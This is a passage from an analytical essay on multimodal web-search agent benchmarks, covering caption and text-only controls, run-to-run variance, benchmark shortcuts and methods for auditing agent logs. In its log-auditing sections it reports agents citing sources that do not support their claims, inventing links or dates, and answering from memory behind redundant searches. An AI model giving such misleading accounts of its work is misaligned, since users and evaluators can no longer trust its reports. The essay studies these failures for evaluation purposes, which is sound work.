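| Qwen3.6-35B, Text | 15, 12 | 9, 6 | 80% | 40% | 1.5 (−2.2 to 5.2) | 0.61 |

Multiplying and dividing the ratio by exp(1.96 × √((b + c)/(|F| × |C|))) gives an approximate 95% interval for the score retained. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash retains 85% of its score with captions, but this estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 65% to 111%. With text tools, the interval is 39% to 75%.

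The Text results are good evidence of a real drop for the two stronger models. Qwen3.6-35B solved so few tasks to begin with that the test could hardly have detected a drop.

The Caption results are inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that all three models lost more tasks than they gained, but the combined count, 38 lost and 27 gained, is compatible with an even split (p ≈ 0.21). Combining the counts also treats the three models' answers to the same tasks as independent. A high p-value doesn't show that captions are as good as images. DeepSeek's interval includes a drop of almost 9 points, which would be a large part of its 22.5% score.

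Accuracy may also be too coarse to show the effect. Qwen3.5-397B solved only two fewer tasks with captions, but its Process Score, which gives partial credit, fell from 32.4% to 25.4%. The captions may have left out some visual information on tasks the model would have failed anyway.

### Why one run is not enough

Wu and colleagues ran each condition once. An agent that runs the same benchmark twice with the same tools loses some tasks and gains others, so the 20 tasks that DeepSeek lost with captions may not all have required seeing the images.

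If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of tasks it solves only in the first of two identical runs is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all tasks. The expected number it solves only in the second is the same. For example, an agent that always solves 20 of the 204 tasks, solves 52 others half the time, and never solves the rest would solve 46 on average, the same number as DeepSeek. In a second run, it would on average fail 13 of the tasks it solved the first time and solve 13 others. It would retain 100% of its score but solve only 72% of the tasks it solved the first time, even though nothing had been removed.

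If DeepSeek behaves like this imaginary agent, chance alone explains all 13 gains and 13 of the 20 losses in the Caption condition. The gains could also have come from the written descriptions, which Wu and colleagues suggest may make image information easier to organise. A single run of each condition is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The Text condition has a similar problem. Its p-value indicates that chance is unlikely to explain the net drop of 21 tasks, but it doesn't show which of the 26 lost tasks depended on the missing tools.

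#### How much identical runs differ

Other benchmarks suggest that the imaginary agent is realistic. Su and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly on AgentVista. The model solved 21.05% of the tasks in one attempt and 26.07% at least once in two attempts. If it scored about 21% on each attempt, it solved 2 × 21.05 − 26.07 = 16.0% of the tasks both times, so a second attempt solved about 76% of the tasks that the first had solved. If the average score was closer to 19%, as Su and colleagues' randomly chosen attempts suggest, the second attempt solved about 64% of them. Over 16 attempts, the model solved 51.67% of the tasks at least once.

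DeepSeek's 57% with captions isn't far below these figures, and its 95% interval, 42% to 70%, includes the lower of them. However, Su and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes output more random than the 0 that Wu and colleagues used for DeepSeek.

A temperature of 0 doesn't make runs identical, though. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, compares pairs of runs that had the same model and settings up to the end of the first attempt. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail in one pair, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) in another. At those rates, 24 to 26 of VisSearch-Bench's 204 tasks would change. DeepSeek's actual numbers were 33 with captions and 31 with text tools. Coding tasks may be more or less stable than web searches, so this is only a rough guide.

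Total scores vary less between runs than individual results do, because losses and gains partly cancel out, but they still vary. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 27.9%, 29.3% and 32.1% in three runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and warns that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. DeepSeek's 3.4-point drop with captions is barely larger, so it could also be noise.

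The McNemar test assumes that chance affects each item separately, so it doesn't account for an hour-long search outage, which can affect many items in the same run. Wu and colleagues allowed either one or three attempts at each model request, depending on the run. If two conditions had different limits, the one with fewer attempts could lose tasks because of failed requests.

### Repeating the full condition

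The remedy is to run the full condition several times and use the variation between those runs as the baseline for every control. A builder can calculate the share of solved items that each pair of full runs has in common, then do the same for full runs paired with control runs. If full runs share 60% of their solved items with each other and 57% with the caption runs, the captions have had very little effect. If full runs share 90% with each other and still only 57% with the caption runs, the captions probably caused most of the losses.

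Controls need repeated runs too. With five runs of each condition, the results for single items become informative. If the agent solves an item in all five runs with images and in none with captions, the item very likely depends on something the captions leave out. An item that the agent solves half the time in either condition has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of showing this pattern, or about one in a thousand. Among the imaginary agent's 52 uncertain items, the expected number of such false alarms is 0.05 with five runs of each condition and 0.8 with three.

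Five runs are also about enough to detect a drop of the size seen with captions. For the imaginary agent, a single score has a standard deviation of √13/204, or 1.8 points, from chance alone, and the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Averaging five runs of each condition cuts that 2.5 to 1.1 points, about a third of the 3.4-point drop. The number of runs needed rises quickly for smaller effects, because halving the noise takes four times as many. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

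Five runs of 204 tasks are not 1,020 independent results, because a hard task is hard in every run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the right procedure on a small scale. Its author ran five tasks three times per configuration, reduced the repeats to one score per task, and compared the configurations on those five pairs. For VisSearch-Bench, this would mean comparing 204 pairs of averages. The McNemar test no longer applies, since the averages aren't simply right or wrong, but a paired t-test or a permutation test does.

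Runs of different conditions should alternate over the same days, so that changes to the web or a faulty search service affect them equally. Saving search results and reusing them for identical requests removes more of this variation. Any saved results that a text-only control will read must not include summaries written by a vision model.

Running all eight conditions five times would be costly, and even Liu and colleagues ran the most expensive models only once. The three conditions without search are cheap because each needs only one model call per question. A builder with a limited budget should spend it on repeating the full condition and the one control that the benchmark's main claim depends on. If the claim is that agents must reason about the picture, that control is the page-text control.

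## What the baselines show about widely used benchmarks

In February 2026, Zeng and colleagues published baseline scores for five widely used benchmarks. Models could take shortcuts on all five, but the most important shortcut varied by benchmark.

The five benchmarks are BrowseComp-VL, MMSearch, SimpleVQA, LiveVQA and FVQA. SimpleVQA asks short factual questions about pictured things, LiveVQA takes its pictures and questions from recent news, and FVQA asks for facts that the picture doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B answered the questions once with the pictures and once with captions written by the larger Qwen3-VL-235B. The text-only Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B received only the captions.

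| Model and input | Search | SimpleVQA | LiveVQA | FVQA | BrowseComp-VL | MMSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, picture | None | 69.7 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| | Whole-image | 75.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 50.3 |
| | Text | 67.3 | 72.7 | 69.3 | 49.9 | 57.3 |
| | Both | 74.7 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 52.9 | 69.6 |
| Gemini, caption | None | 54.0 | 46.3 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 28.1 |
| | Text | 54.7 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 33.3 |
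| Qwen, picture | None | 56.3 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 29.6 | 18.7 |
| | Whole-image | 67.7 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| | Text | 48.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 40.9 |
| | Both | 70.0 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 46.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen, caption | None | 51.7 | 42.0 | 31.0 | 31.3 | 15.8 |
| | Text | 49.0 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Tongyi, caption | None | 49.7 | 44.7 | 31.7 | 29.4 | 14.6 |
| | Text | 46.3 | 60.7 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 45.0 |

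The percentages are consistent with samples of 300 questions each from SimpleVQA, LiveVQA and FVQA, and with the 171 MMSearch questions that have pictures, so a difference of 2 points amounts to three to six questions. On VDR-Bench, which Zeng and colleagues built to resist these shortcuts, no model scored above 10.6% in any of these conditions.

### The main leak in each benchmark

The next table compares three possible leaks: memory, text search and whole-image search. Each pair of figures lists Gemini first and Qwen second, and both models saw the picture. "Kept without search" is the no-search score as a share of the score with both searches. Gains are in points over the no-search score.

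| Benchmark | Main leak | Kept without search | Gain from text search | Gain from whole-image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | Memory | 93%, 80% | −2.4, −8.0 | 5.6, 11.4 |
| LiveVQA | Text search | 79%, 68% | 12.4, 10.6 | 4.0, 5.6 |
| BrowseComp-VL | Text search, after memory | 81%, 64% | 6.8, 7.9 | −0.5, 5.5 |
| FVQA | Whole-image search | 80%, 47% | 8.6, 10.3 | 6.0, 19.0 |
| MMSearch | Whole-image search, then text search | 57%, 28% | 17.5, 22.2 | 10.5, 17.6 |

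SimpleVQA is the clearest case of models answering from memory. Gemini scored 69.7% with no search, and text search lowered both Gemini's and Qwen's scores. Answering from memory here includes recognising the subject of the picture, which takes vision. Replacing the picture with a caption lowered Gemini's score by 15.7 points but Qwen's by only 4.6, probably because a larger Qwen model wrote the captions. That model would name most of what the smaller Qwen could recognise, but perhaps not everything Gemini could.

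On LiveVQA and BrowseComp-VL, text search helped more than whole-image search. For Gemini, whole-image search made no real difference on BrowseComp-VL (43.1% without it and 42.6% with it). This fits how the builders made the questions, by replacing a name in a text question with a picture of the thing named. If Gemini already recognises the thing, an image search adds nothing, and the rest of the question is a text problem. Qwen gained 5.5 points from whole-image search, perhaps because it recognised fewer of the pictures.

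FVQA is harder to classify because whole-image search helped Qwen more than text search did, and the reverse was true for Gemini. This again suggests that the stronger model could name more subjects by itself. A benchmark's main shortcut therefore depends partly on the model being tested.

The MMSearch results look most like what the fixed workflow would produce. Qwen gained 17.6 points from whole-image search alone and 22.2 from text search alone, but 48.0 from the two together, which is 8.2 more than the sum of the separate gains. This would be expected if the image search supplies a name that the text search then uses. Gemini's gain from both was only 1.8 points more than the sum of its separate gains.

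### How far the study supports the central claim

Zeng and colleagues argue that the gains from text search alone reveal leaks in the wording of the questions. This doesn't follow, because the models could still see the picture and put what they saw into a text query.

The caption results are better evidence. On LiveVQA, Tongyi, a text-only model, scored 60.7% with captions and text search, while Qwen, a vision-language model, scored 62.7% with the pictures and both kinds of search. On BrowseComp-VL, Tongyi scored 44.4% and Qwen 46.6%. Tongyi's training in long searches probably explains some of why it came so close.

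On MMSearch, text search raised Tongyi's score from 14.6% to 45.0%, while Qwen rose from 18.7% to 66.7% with both text and image search. Tongyi got about two-thirds of Qwen's score without seeing a picture or running an image search. To get the other 21.7 points, Qwen may have needed to look at the pictures, or it may have needed only the names in the titles of the pages its image search found, which Tongyi never received.

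Gemini's results also suggest that whether captions can replace the pictures in MMSearch depends on the model. With text search, Gemini scored 57.3% when given the pictures and 33.3% when given captions instead, a loss of 24.0 points, while Qwen lost only 2.9 points.

Zeng and colleagues didn't run a page-text control, so their study only indirectly supports the central claim that the search engine recognizes the image and the model only has to read. Whole-image search helps a lot on some benchmarks, and a text-only model can do much of the remaining work.

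### The caption test in MM-ContextFold

A later experiment seems to point the other way. In *MM-ContextFold*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plans in text and loads the question's pictures only for subtasks that need them. When they replaced the pictures with captions, the average score fell from 63.2% to 46.9% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 58.1% to 36.7% with Qwen3.5-35B.

The averages cover 1,727 questions from seven benchmarks. SimpleVQA, LiveVQA, BrowseComp-VL and MMSearch are among the five widely used benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues examined. The other three are MMSearch-Plus, VDR-Bench and WorldVQA, in which models must name pictured things, many of them rare.

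Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to fine visual details that the captions leave out. But in the caption run the agent also lost reverse image search, leaving it with only text search and page reading. Another of their runs makes it possible to separate the two losses. In that run, the agent wrote a short description of each picture at the start and could not look at it again, but it could still send the picture to Google Lens and read the results.

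The table splits the total drop into two steps. Each pair gives the loss in points for Gemini 3 Flash and then Qwen3.5-35B.

| Benchmark | Losing sight of the picture | Then losing reverse image search |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 6.0, 10.0 | 12.0, 14.7 |
| LiveVQA | 5.0, 8.4 | 6.9, 0.7 |
| BrowseComp-VL | 10.0, 13.0 | 3.7, 4.3 |
| MMSearch | 6.8, 11.1 | 10.5, 24.7 |
| All seven | 6.7, 9.7 | 9.6, 11.7 |

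More than half of the average drop came from losing reverse image search. On MMSearch, that loss accounted for 61% of Gemini's drop and 69% of Qwen's. On BrowseComp-VL, by contrast, most of the drop came from losing the picture itself. That agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that image search adds little there, but it suggests that a short description is a poor replacement for those pictures. The agent wrote its descriptions to help it plan, and Tian and colleagues deliberately kept them brief, so fuller captions might have preserved more of the score.

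The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest, because one team emphasises how much of the score remains and the other how much is lost. Zeng and colleagues' figures allow nearly the same comparison as Tian and colleagues' experiment, between the picture with both searches and the caption with text search. In Zeng and colleagues' figures, switching to the caption with text search lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by an average of 21 points and Qwen3-VL-30B's by 19 points across SimpleVQA, LiveVQA, BrowseComp-VL and MMSearch. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the average losses on those four benchmarks were 15 and 22 points.

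### The closest runs to a page-text control

The run that kept Google Lens but hid the picture is close to the missing page-text control. On MMSearch, the agent retained 92% of its score with Gemini (76.0%, down from 82.8%) and 85% with Qwen (65.1%, down from 76.2%). This is the strongest evidence so far that most MMSearch questions require little looking at the picture once a search engine has processed it. The test isn't clean, though, because the model had seen the picture once and could compare its own description with the search results.

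Tian and colleagues also ran an ordinary search agent that never saw the question's pictures. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, it scored 47.3% with Gemini, compared with 57.6% when the pictures stayed in view. Gemini with the pictures but no tools scored 47.5%, about the same as the agent without pictures. With Qwen, removing the pictures lowered the agent's score much more, from 51.1% to 27.6%.

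The experimenters describe the rest of this agent's loop as unchanged, so it would still be able to send a picture to Google Lens without seeing it. The agent also keeps the images its searches return. If Google Lens finds a near-duplicate, the agent gets back much of what the experimenters removed. A proper page-text control would discard those images too.

Liu and colleagues tested how much an agent relies on the images its searches return by hiding those images but keeping the question's own image in view. From starting scores near 80%, the agent lost only 1.6 points on LiveVQA, 4.7 on SimpleVQA and 5.6 on FVQA. Images found during the search therefore contribute little to scores on these older benchmarks, at least for this agent. On MMSearch-Plus, however, its score fell from 37.8% to 23.3%.

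None of these studies hid both kinds of image at once. Doing so is the most useful experiment still to run on MMSearch, and it would need only 171 questions.

### A claim that there is no shortcut

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *ToolSmith*, where they attribute accuracy to reasoning over several steps instead of a retrieval shortcut. They tested agents on 13 benchmarks, including the five widely used ones that Zeng and colleagues examined, and report that they never saw the search tools return the reference answer word for word from a web page.

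One of the examples in *ToolSmith*, which writes new tools for an agent, makes this hard to accept. The example shows a picture of a man and asks, "What year did he give $50M to create the Hastings Initiative?" The basic agent skipped identifying the man and credited the gift to Eric Schmidt. One of the new tools first identified him as Reed Hastings, and a single text search then returned the correct year. Identifying the man and then searching once is the fixed workflow, and the question even contains his surname.

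Sun and colleagues explain the benefit of their generated tools in similar terms. The most useful tools combine a reverse image search and a fact lookup in one call, so the agent identifies the subject before it searches for text. On MMSearch, the generated tools raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.5% to 55.6%. This is a sensible way to improve a search assistant, but it also shows that a single tool can handle part of the workflow without improving the model's visual reasoning.

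GPT-5 scored 66.3% on SimpleVQA without tools and 68.3% with the basic tool set, which supports the view that the benchmark mostly tests memory. However, GPT-5 refused some questions about the identity of real people, and the judge marked each refusal wrong, so the scores could understate how much the tools help.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores on all five benchmarks have risen since Zeng and colleagues' study. The highest later scores in the table come from *Search-RSI* (2026), in which Lv, Wang and colleagues trained a search agent of that name and compared it with other models. The no-search column gives the highest figure from any study in this section.

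| Benchmark | Best in Zeng and colleagues' study | Best later score | Best no-search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 75.3% | 87.6% (Search-RSI 27B) | 75.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| LiveVQA | 76.3% | 90.3% (GPT-5.5) | 73.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| FVQA | 75.7% | 85.5% (Search-RSI 27B) | 60.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| BrowseComp-VL | 52.9% | 68.2% (GPT-5.5) | 47.0% (GPT-5.2) |
| MMSearch | 69.6% | 91.0% (Search-RSI 27B) | 59.5% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

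Developers have released newer models since, so the best achievable scores are probably higher. BrowseComp-VL is the only one of the five with much room left for scores to rise.

The no-search scores have risen too. On MMSearch, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39.8% of the questions correctly without tools, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 59.5%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.8% with Tian and colleagues' full system, so it could reach 72% of that score using only the picture and its own knowledge. Memory may now be the main shortcut in MMSearch for some models, even though its builders chose questions that the models of 2024 could not answer unaided.

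Small differences between these scores mean little, because the research teams use different tools, limits and judge models. Lv and colleagues warn that many rows in their own comparison differ in tools and budgets. The same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 66.7% on MMSearch when Zeng and colleagues gave it both searches, but 52.2% in Liu and colleagues' software, which offers a larger set of tools. Sun and colleagues also use a lenient judge, which accepts a correct answer anywhere in the agent's response.

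The questions can differ as well. *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) lists 1,013 English questions in SimpleVQA and 3,602 in LiveVQA, but Sun and colleagues used 300 from each, and Tian and colleagues used 245 from LiveVQA. "FVQA" can mean either a 2017 dataset or an 1,800-question test set from 2025. The newer set has 600 automatically generated questions that people checked, 600 corrected questions from an older benchmark called InfoSeek, and 600 questions that experts wrote. Zeng and colleagues cite the 2017 dataset, but they may have used a sample of the newer set, because their no-search score for Qwen3-VL-30B (34.7%) is close to the 32.7% that Sun and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL-32B on that set.

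### What a high MMSearch score can support

A high MMSearch score is good evidence that an agent can use a search engine to help identify the subject of a picture and then find a fact about it. Lv and colleagues reproduce a typical item, in which the agent sees a map of the United States with one state marked in red and must name the AI-related bill that state enacted in August 2024. An agent that answers correctly has probably identified the state and then found the bill, a useful ability in a search assistant. But it could also have started from the date and looked for states that enacted such a bill that month.

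An MMSearch score is weak evidence of visual reasoning and doesn't reliably predict results on benchmarks that require more of it. Liu and colleagues list HyperEyes, a 30-billion-parameter search agent, at 86.9% on MMSearch, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 80.7%. On MMSearch-Plus, whose questions depend on small visual clues, HyperEyes scored 31.5% and Opus 61.4%. The HyperEyes figures come from its developers' own set-up, which may explain some of the reversal.

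The same thing happened between two models that Liu and colleagues ran with the same tools. Kimi K2.6, an open model, beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.3 points on MMSearch (81.1% to 77.8%). On VisTarget-Bench, where the agent has to find a particular image and read the answer from it, Kimi trailed by 15.5 points (33.8% to 49.3%).

MMSearch is also too small to rank the leading models. For a score of 80% on 171 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, which ran each model once, Gemini 3.6 Flash (80.1%) led GPT-5.6 Sol (77.8%) by four questions.

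Anyone who cites an MMSearch score should also give the same model's score without search. Gemini 3 Flash scores 59.5% without search and 82.8% with it, and the difference is a fair estimate of what the search tools added. Neither score measures how much of the 82.8% required the model to look closely at a picture.

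## Checking agent logs for visual evidence

A baseline can show that a question has a shortcut, but somebody has to read the agent log to find out whether an agent used the shortcut in a particular run. For example, an agent might identify a match from the stripe on a player's sleeve, even though it could have found the match's name in a page title.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, so a log is better evidence of where a fact first appeared than of why the agent relied on it.

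### Tracing each fact to its source

A reader can check a log in six steps:

1. List the facts that the answer depends on. The reference solution is a good start, but the agent may have found another valid route.
2. Find the first place where each fact appears, including the queries that the agent wrote.
3. Label the source of the fact: the question's wording, the pixels, the title of an image search result, the text of a page, or memory. If a fact appears in a query before any result has mentioned it, the agent saw it, remembered it or guessed it.
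4. Check whether the agent compared the question's picture with a picture from the source, and note which model made the comparison.
5. Check that the cited evidence supports the fact, and look for results that contradict it.
6. If the source is still unclear, restart the run just before the fact appeared, with the picture hidden, and repeat this several times. If the fact keeps appearing, the agent didn't need the pixels at that point.

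An agent that names Robert Downey Jr. from a poster uses both the poster's image and its own memory, so "recognition" is a more accurate label for this step. "Memory" then covers facts the picture can't show, such as who acted with him in another film.

The *Clair Obscur* log that Tao and colleagues print is good for practice. The agent must list the games that the publisher of a character's game released in 2024, excluding those from the publisher's white-label service.

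| Fact | First appearance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The character comes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* | Cropped search | Result titles, with Gemini's notes on how well the pictures match |
| The publisher is Kepler Interactive | Cropped search | Text of two pages; a third page's summary names Hello Games |
| The white-label service is Kepler Ghost | Text search | Page text |
| Four other games came out in 2024 | Text search | Page text |

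The agent's only visual work was choosing the character's box from a set that annotators had drawn on the picture in advance. It relied on the search for the rest. Its citations would mislead anyone who read only the final answer. As support for the game's name, the agent cites five pages from the later text search. The summaries of those pages include the publisher's name but nothing about the picture, so they can't show that this character belongs to this game.

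A second log from the same benchmark is harder to label. The question is "Which city is this?", and the picture shows a street with palm trees and blue flags. The agent crops a flag and searches with the cropped image, which returns nothing useful. It then searches for the name on the flag, "NIKOO", and gets companies in Japan and Hong Kong and a hotel in Iran. Next, it zooms in on two signs, one of them a Russian advertisement for a Thai spa, and searches for "NIKOO Sochi".

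No earlier result had mentioned Sochi. The agent explained that palm trees and Russian signs suggested a city in southern Russia, so the name came from the image and general knowledge. Tao and colleagues present this as a successful run, and it did use visual evidence, but the verification was weak. The agent found companies with similar names in Sochi, but it had put "Sochi" in the query, and it never compared the street with a photograph of the city.

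Logs are just as useful for explaining wrong answers. Tao and colleagues labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors by hand, and in 51.1% of them the agent had found no relevant information. A low score on a visual benchmark can therefore reflect poor searching as much as poor visual perception.

### What tool counts miss

Counting tool calls takes much less work than reading logs. Tao and colleagues counted how often an agent ran an image search right after zooming in on part of a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so after 34 of 134 zooms (25%), Qwen2.5-VL-72B after 15 of 142 (11%) and o3 after 18 of 627 (3%).

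o3 may use more visual evidence than this count suggests. It zoomed in far more often than the other models, and Tao and colleagues think it often did so only to get a clearer view. The count also leaves out any image search that came two steps later. And o3 and Gemini usually turned the lettering in a picture into a text query, which meant reading the picture but left no image search in the log.

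The zoom tool's effect on the scores is also hard to measure. With it, o3 correctly answered 42 questions that it had previously missed, but only one of those 42 logs contained a zoom followed directly by an image search. For Gemini, 5 of 39 logs did. o3's total rose by only about five questions, so it must have missed about 37 that it had previously answered correctly. Much of the change in both directions is probably ordinary variation between runs.

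Reading the logs gives better evidence. Tao and colleagues read logs of o3's failures on easy questions and found that o3 never ran an image search in 9 out of 10 of them. But they sampled only questions that o3 got right when given the image search results. That selection favours runs without an image search, so the figure is not an estimate of how often o3 skips image search.

A high count isn't a good sign either. In Tao and colleagues' data, wrong runs typically contained more searches than correct ones, perhaps because stuck agents keep searching. Wu and colleagues found that more tool calls did not always mean higher accuracy on VisSearch-Bench.

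A vision-language model can look at the question's picture without calling any tool. Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) found in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* that Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a picture before its first tool call. Adding reverse image search raised its accuracy by only 4.8 points, compared with 13.9 to 18.9 points for three other models. A count of image searches would therefore rank Gemini 3.1 Pro low on visual effort because it can often recognize pictures without searching.

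### Entity recall and "lazy search"

Some benchmark builders automate part of the log reading. For each question in VDR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues list the entities, such as people, places and products, that a solver should find. A judge model compares this list with the entities in the agent's log and passes the run if the log covers the list. Entity recall is the share of runs that pass.

If an agent's accuracy is higher than its entity recall, some of its correct answers came from runs that failed the entity check. On one test set, GPT-5 answered 20.4% of the questions correctly, but its entity recall was only 14.0%. At least 6.4 points of its accuracy, nearly a third of its correct answers, must have come from runs that failed the check. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Qwen models also had higher accuracy than recall. Runs that fail the check but end in a correct answer may contain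 guesses, remembered answers or valid routes that the entity list doesn't include, so they are the ones to read first. Two agents that researchers had trained for this kind of search had higher recall than accuracy. The larger one had 45.0% recall and 37.8% accuracy, so it sometimes found the right entities and still gave a wrong answer.

An agent can pass the entity check without looking carefully at anything. Like VisSearch-Bench's Process Score, entity recall gives full credit for a name from a page title. It also credits a name that the agent remembered and then searched for. Because it doesn't penalise irrelevant entities, it favours an agent that collects many names.

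Zeng and colleagues use the term "lazy search" for models that rely on what they already know and avoid their search tools. They use it to explain why, with cropped search and text search, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B scored 21.2%, ahead of GPT-5 (19.2%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%) and Claude 4 Sonnet (13.2%). When the researchers pushed the models to crop and search over several turns, Gemini's accuracy rose to 30.0%, the highest of the group.

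Gemini's improvement fits the explanation, since it suggests that the model could already have searched better. But accuracy doesn't measure how often a model searched. The new procedure also encouraged the models to check pictures against text, which might have helped without any extra searches. Tao and colleagues' logs of o3 skipping image search are more direct evidence that the behaviour exists, though they come from another benchmark.

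### Checklists and chain scores

Another approach is to list the intermediate conclusions a solver needs and check each one. MM-BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 224 questions, has a checklist for each question, with three items on average. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has 102 questions, with checklists averaging 12.1 conclusions.

Checklists support several scores. Let y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let aⱼ be 1 if the response correctly states conclusion j of m. For one question:

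- strict accuracy = y × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₘ
- checklist score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m
- dependency-aware score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m, where sⱼ is aⱼ multiplied by the s of every conclusion that j directly depends on

Strict accuracy is 1 only if the answer and every conclusion are correct. In the dependency-aware score, a conclusion counts only if everything it depends on also counts.

One Mr.LHDR question starts with a photograph of an iPhone 15 Pro Max and leads through the phone's titanium frame to an aircraft, a museum, the Smithsonian Institution and a word on a shirt in a video. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research mistook the phone for a Samsung and missed the first seven conclusions, but still reached the Smithsonian. The judge credited 2 of the 11 conclusions. Under the dependency rule, neither should get credit, because the model missed earlier conclusions they depend on.

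These scores are meant to describe the process, but the judge is given only the final response, not the log. VisSearch-Bench's Process Score has the same limitation because it is based on the intermediate results that an agent reports with its answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't be used to establish whether a conclusion came from retrieval.

Models can therefore earn a lot of credit from memory. On Mr.LHDR, Gemini 3.1 Pro without a search tool got a dependency-aware score of 70.1%, almost the same as GPT-5.5 with web search (70.3%). On VisSearch-Bench, GPT-5.5 without tools got a Process Score of 22.6%, close to the 23.3% that Qwen3.6-35B got with a full set of search tools.

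An agent's score can also depend on how much of its work it writes out. Guo and colleagues did not ask agents to state their intermediate conclusions, so an agent that did all the work but replied in one line would lose most of its credit. This may partly explain why o3 fell from 34.3% on final answers to 15.7% on strict accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell only from 29.4% to 27.5%. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring every system to report the same intermediate results.

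Judges can also be too lenient. Another Mr.LHDR question includes a picture of the Pontcysyllte Aqueduct in Wales, and the first checklist item is to identify the aqueduct. The response that Guo and colleagues print starts from the island of Anglesey and never names the aqueduct or mentions the picture, yet the judge marked the aqueduct as correctly identified. Anyone using the score as evidence of visual recognition would count this run as a success.

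#### Withholding the picture

Guo and colleagues also ran Qwen3-VL-235B on all 102 questions with and without the pictures.

| Score | With picture | Without picture | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 7.8% | 3.9% | 50% |
| Checklist | 39.3% | 26.9% | 68% |
| Dependency-aware | 34.2% | 21.6% | 63% |

The number of correct final answers fell only from eight to four, which is too few questions to show much. The chain scores are more informative, and they clearly show that the pictures helped. The dependency-aware score fell by 12.6 points, with a 95% interval of 6.9 to 18.9, and it fell under all 12 judge models that Guo and colleagues tried.

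Even so, the model kept almost two-thirds of its dependency-aware score without them. This is surprising because the benchmark's rules reject any question that text-only search can answer, but the printed examples suggest how it happens. One question shows a book cover and asks about its publisher, then mentions "the publisher's Penguin logo". The aqueduct question describes an island with a suspension bridge and a railway station famous for its very long name, which is enough to identify Anglesey. In both cases, the text reveals what the solver was supposed to learn from the picture. In the phone question, o4-mini Deep Research reached the Smithsonian with the wrong phone, so that step doesn't require the right one, but a solver still has to see the shirt in the video.

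### Silent failures

Wu, Gao and Yang ran four models on 200 MMSearch-Plus questions, with at most 10 tool calls each. They gave a judge model the whole log, along with the question, the picture and the reference answer, and had it look for six kinds of "silent failure", faults in the process that the final answer doesn't reveal. They then compared its verdicts on 100 runs with those of a judge from another model family.

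| Label | What the agent does | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality shortcut | Answers without making enough use of the picture | 25% | 0.031 |
| Phantom grounding | Cites a source that doesn't support the claim | 75% | 0.260 |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | Gets the answer right despite a false step or piece of evidence | 99% | – |
| Over-retrieval laundering | Runs redundant searches, then answers from memory | 66% | 0.301 |
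| Cross-modal contradiction | Follows page text that conflicts with the picture | 79% | 0.467 |
| Provenance hallucination | Invents a link, date or source | 96% | 0.322 |
| (Final answer correct) | | 98% | 0.817 |

Cohen's κ corrects raw agreement for chance. It is defined as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. κ is unreliable for rare labels, which is why provenance hallucination has a low κ despite 96% agreement.

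Wu, Gao and Yang define the true correctness rate as the share of runs with a correct answer and none of the six labels. They calculate it only for runs that ended in a substantive answer.

| Model | Runs with an answer | Accuracy | True correctness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 124 | 61.3% | 54.0% |
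| GPT-4o | 175 | 22.9% | 22.3% |

Leaving out unfinished runs flatters the models. Over all 200 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 39.0%.

The last two columns differ by about 16 of the 207 correct answers, and nine of those came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this judge found a faulty process behind few correct answers. But the result depends heavily on the judge, especially for modality shortcuts, which matter most here. The two judges agreed on that label in 25% of the 100 runs (κ = 0.031), so one must have applied it to more than three-quarters of the runs and the other to fewer than a quarter. A different judge could have produced a much lower true correctness rate from the same logs.

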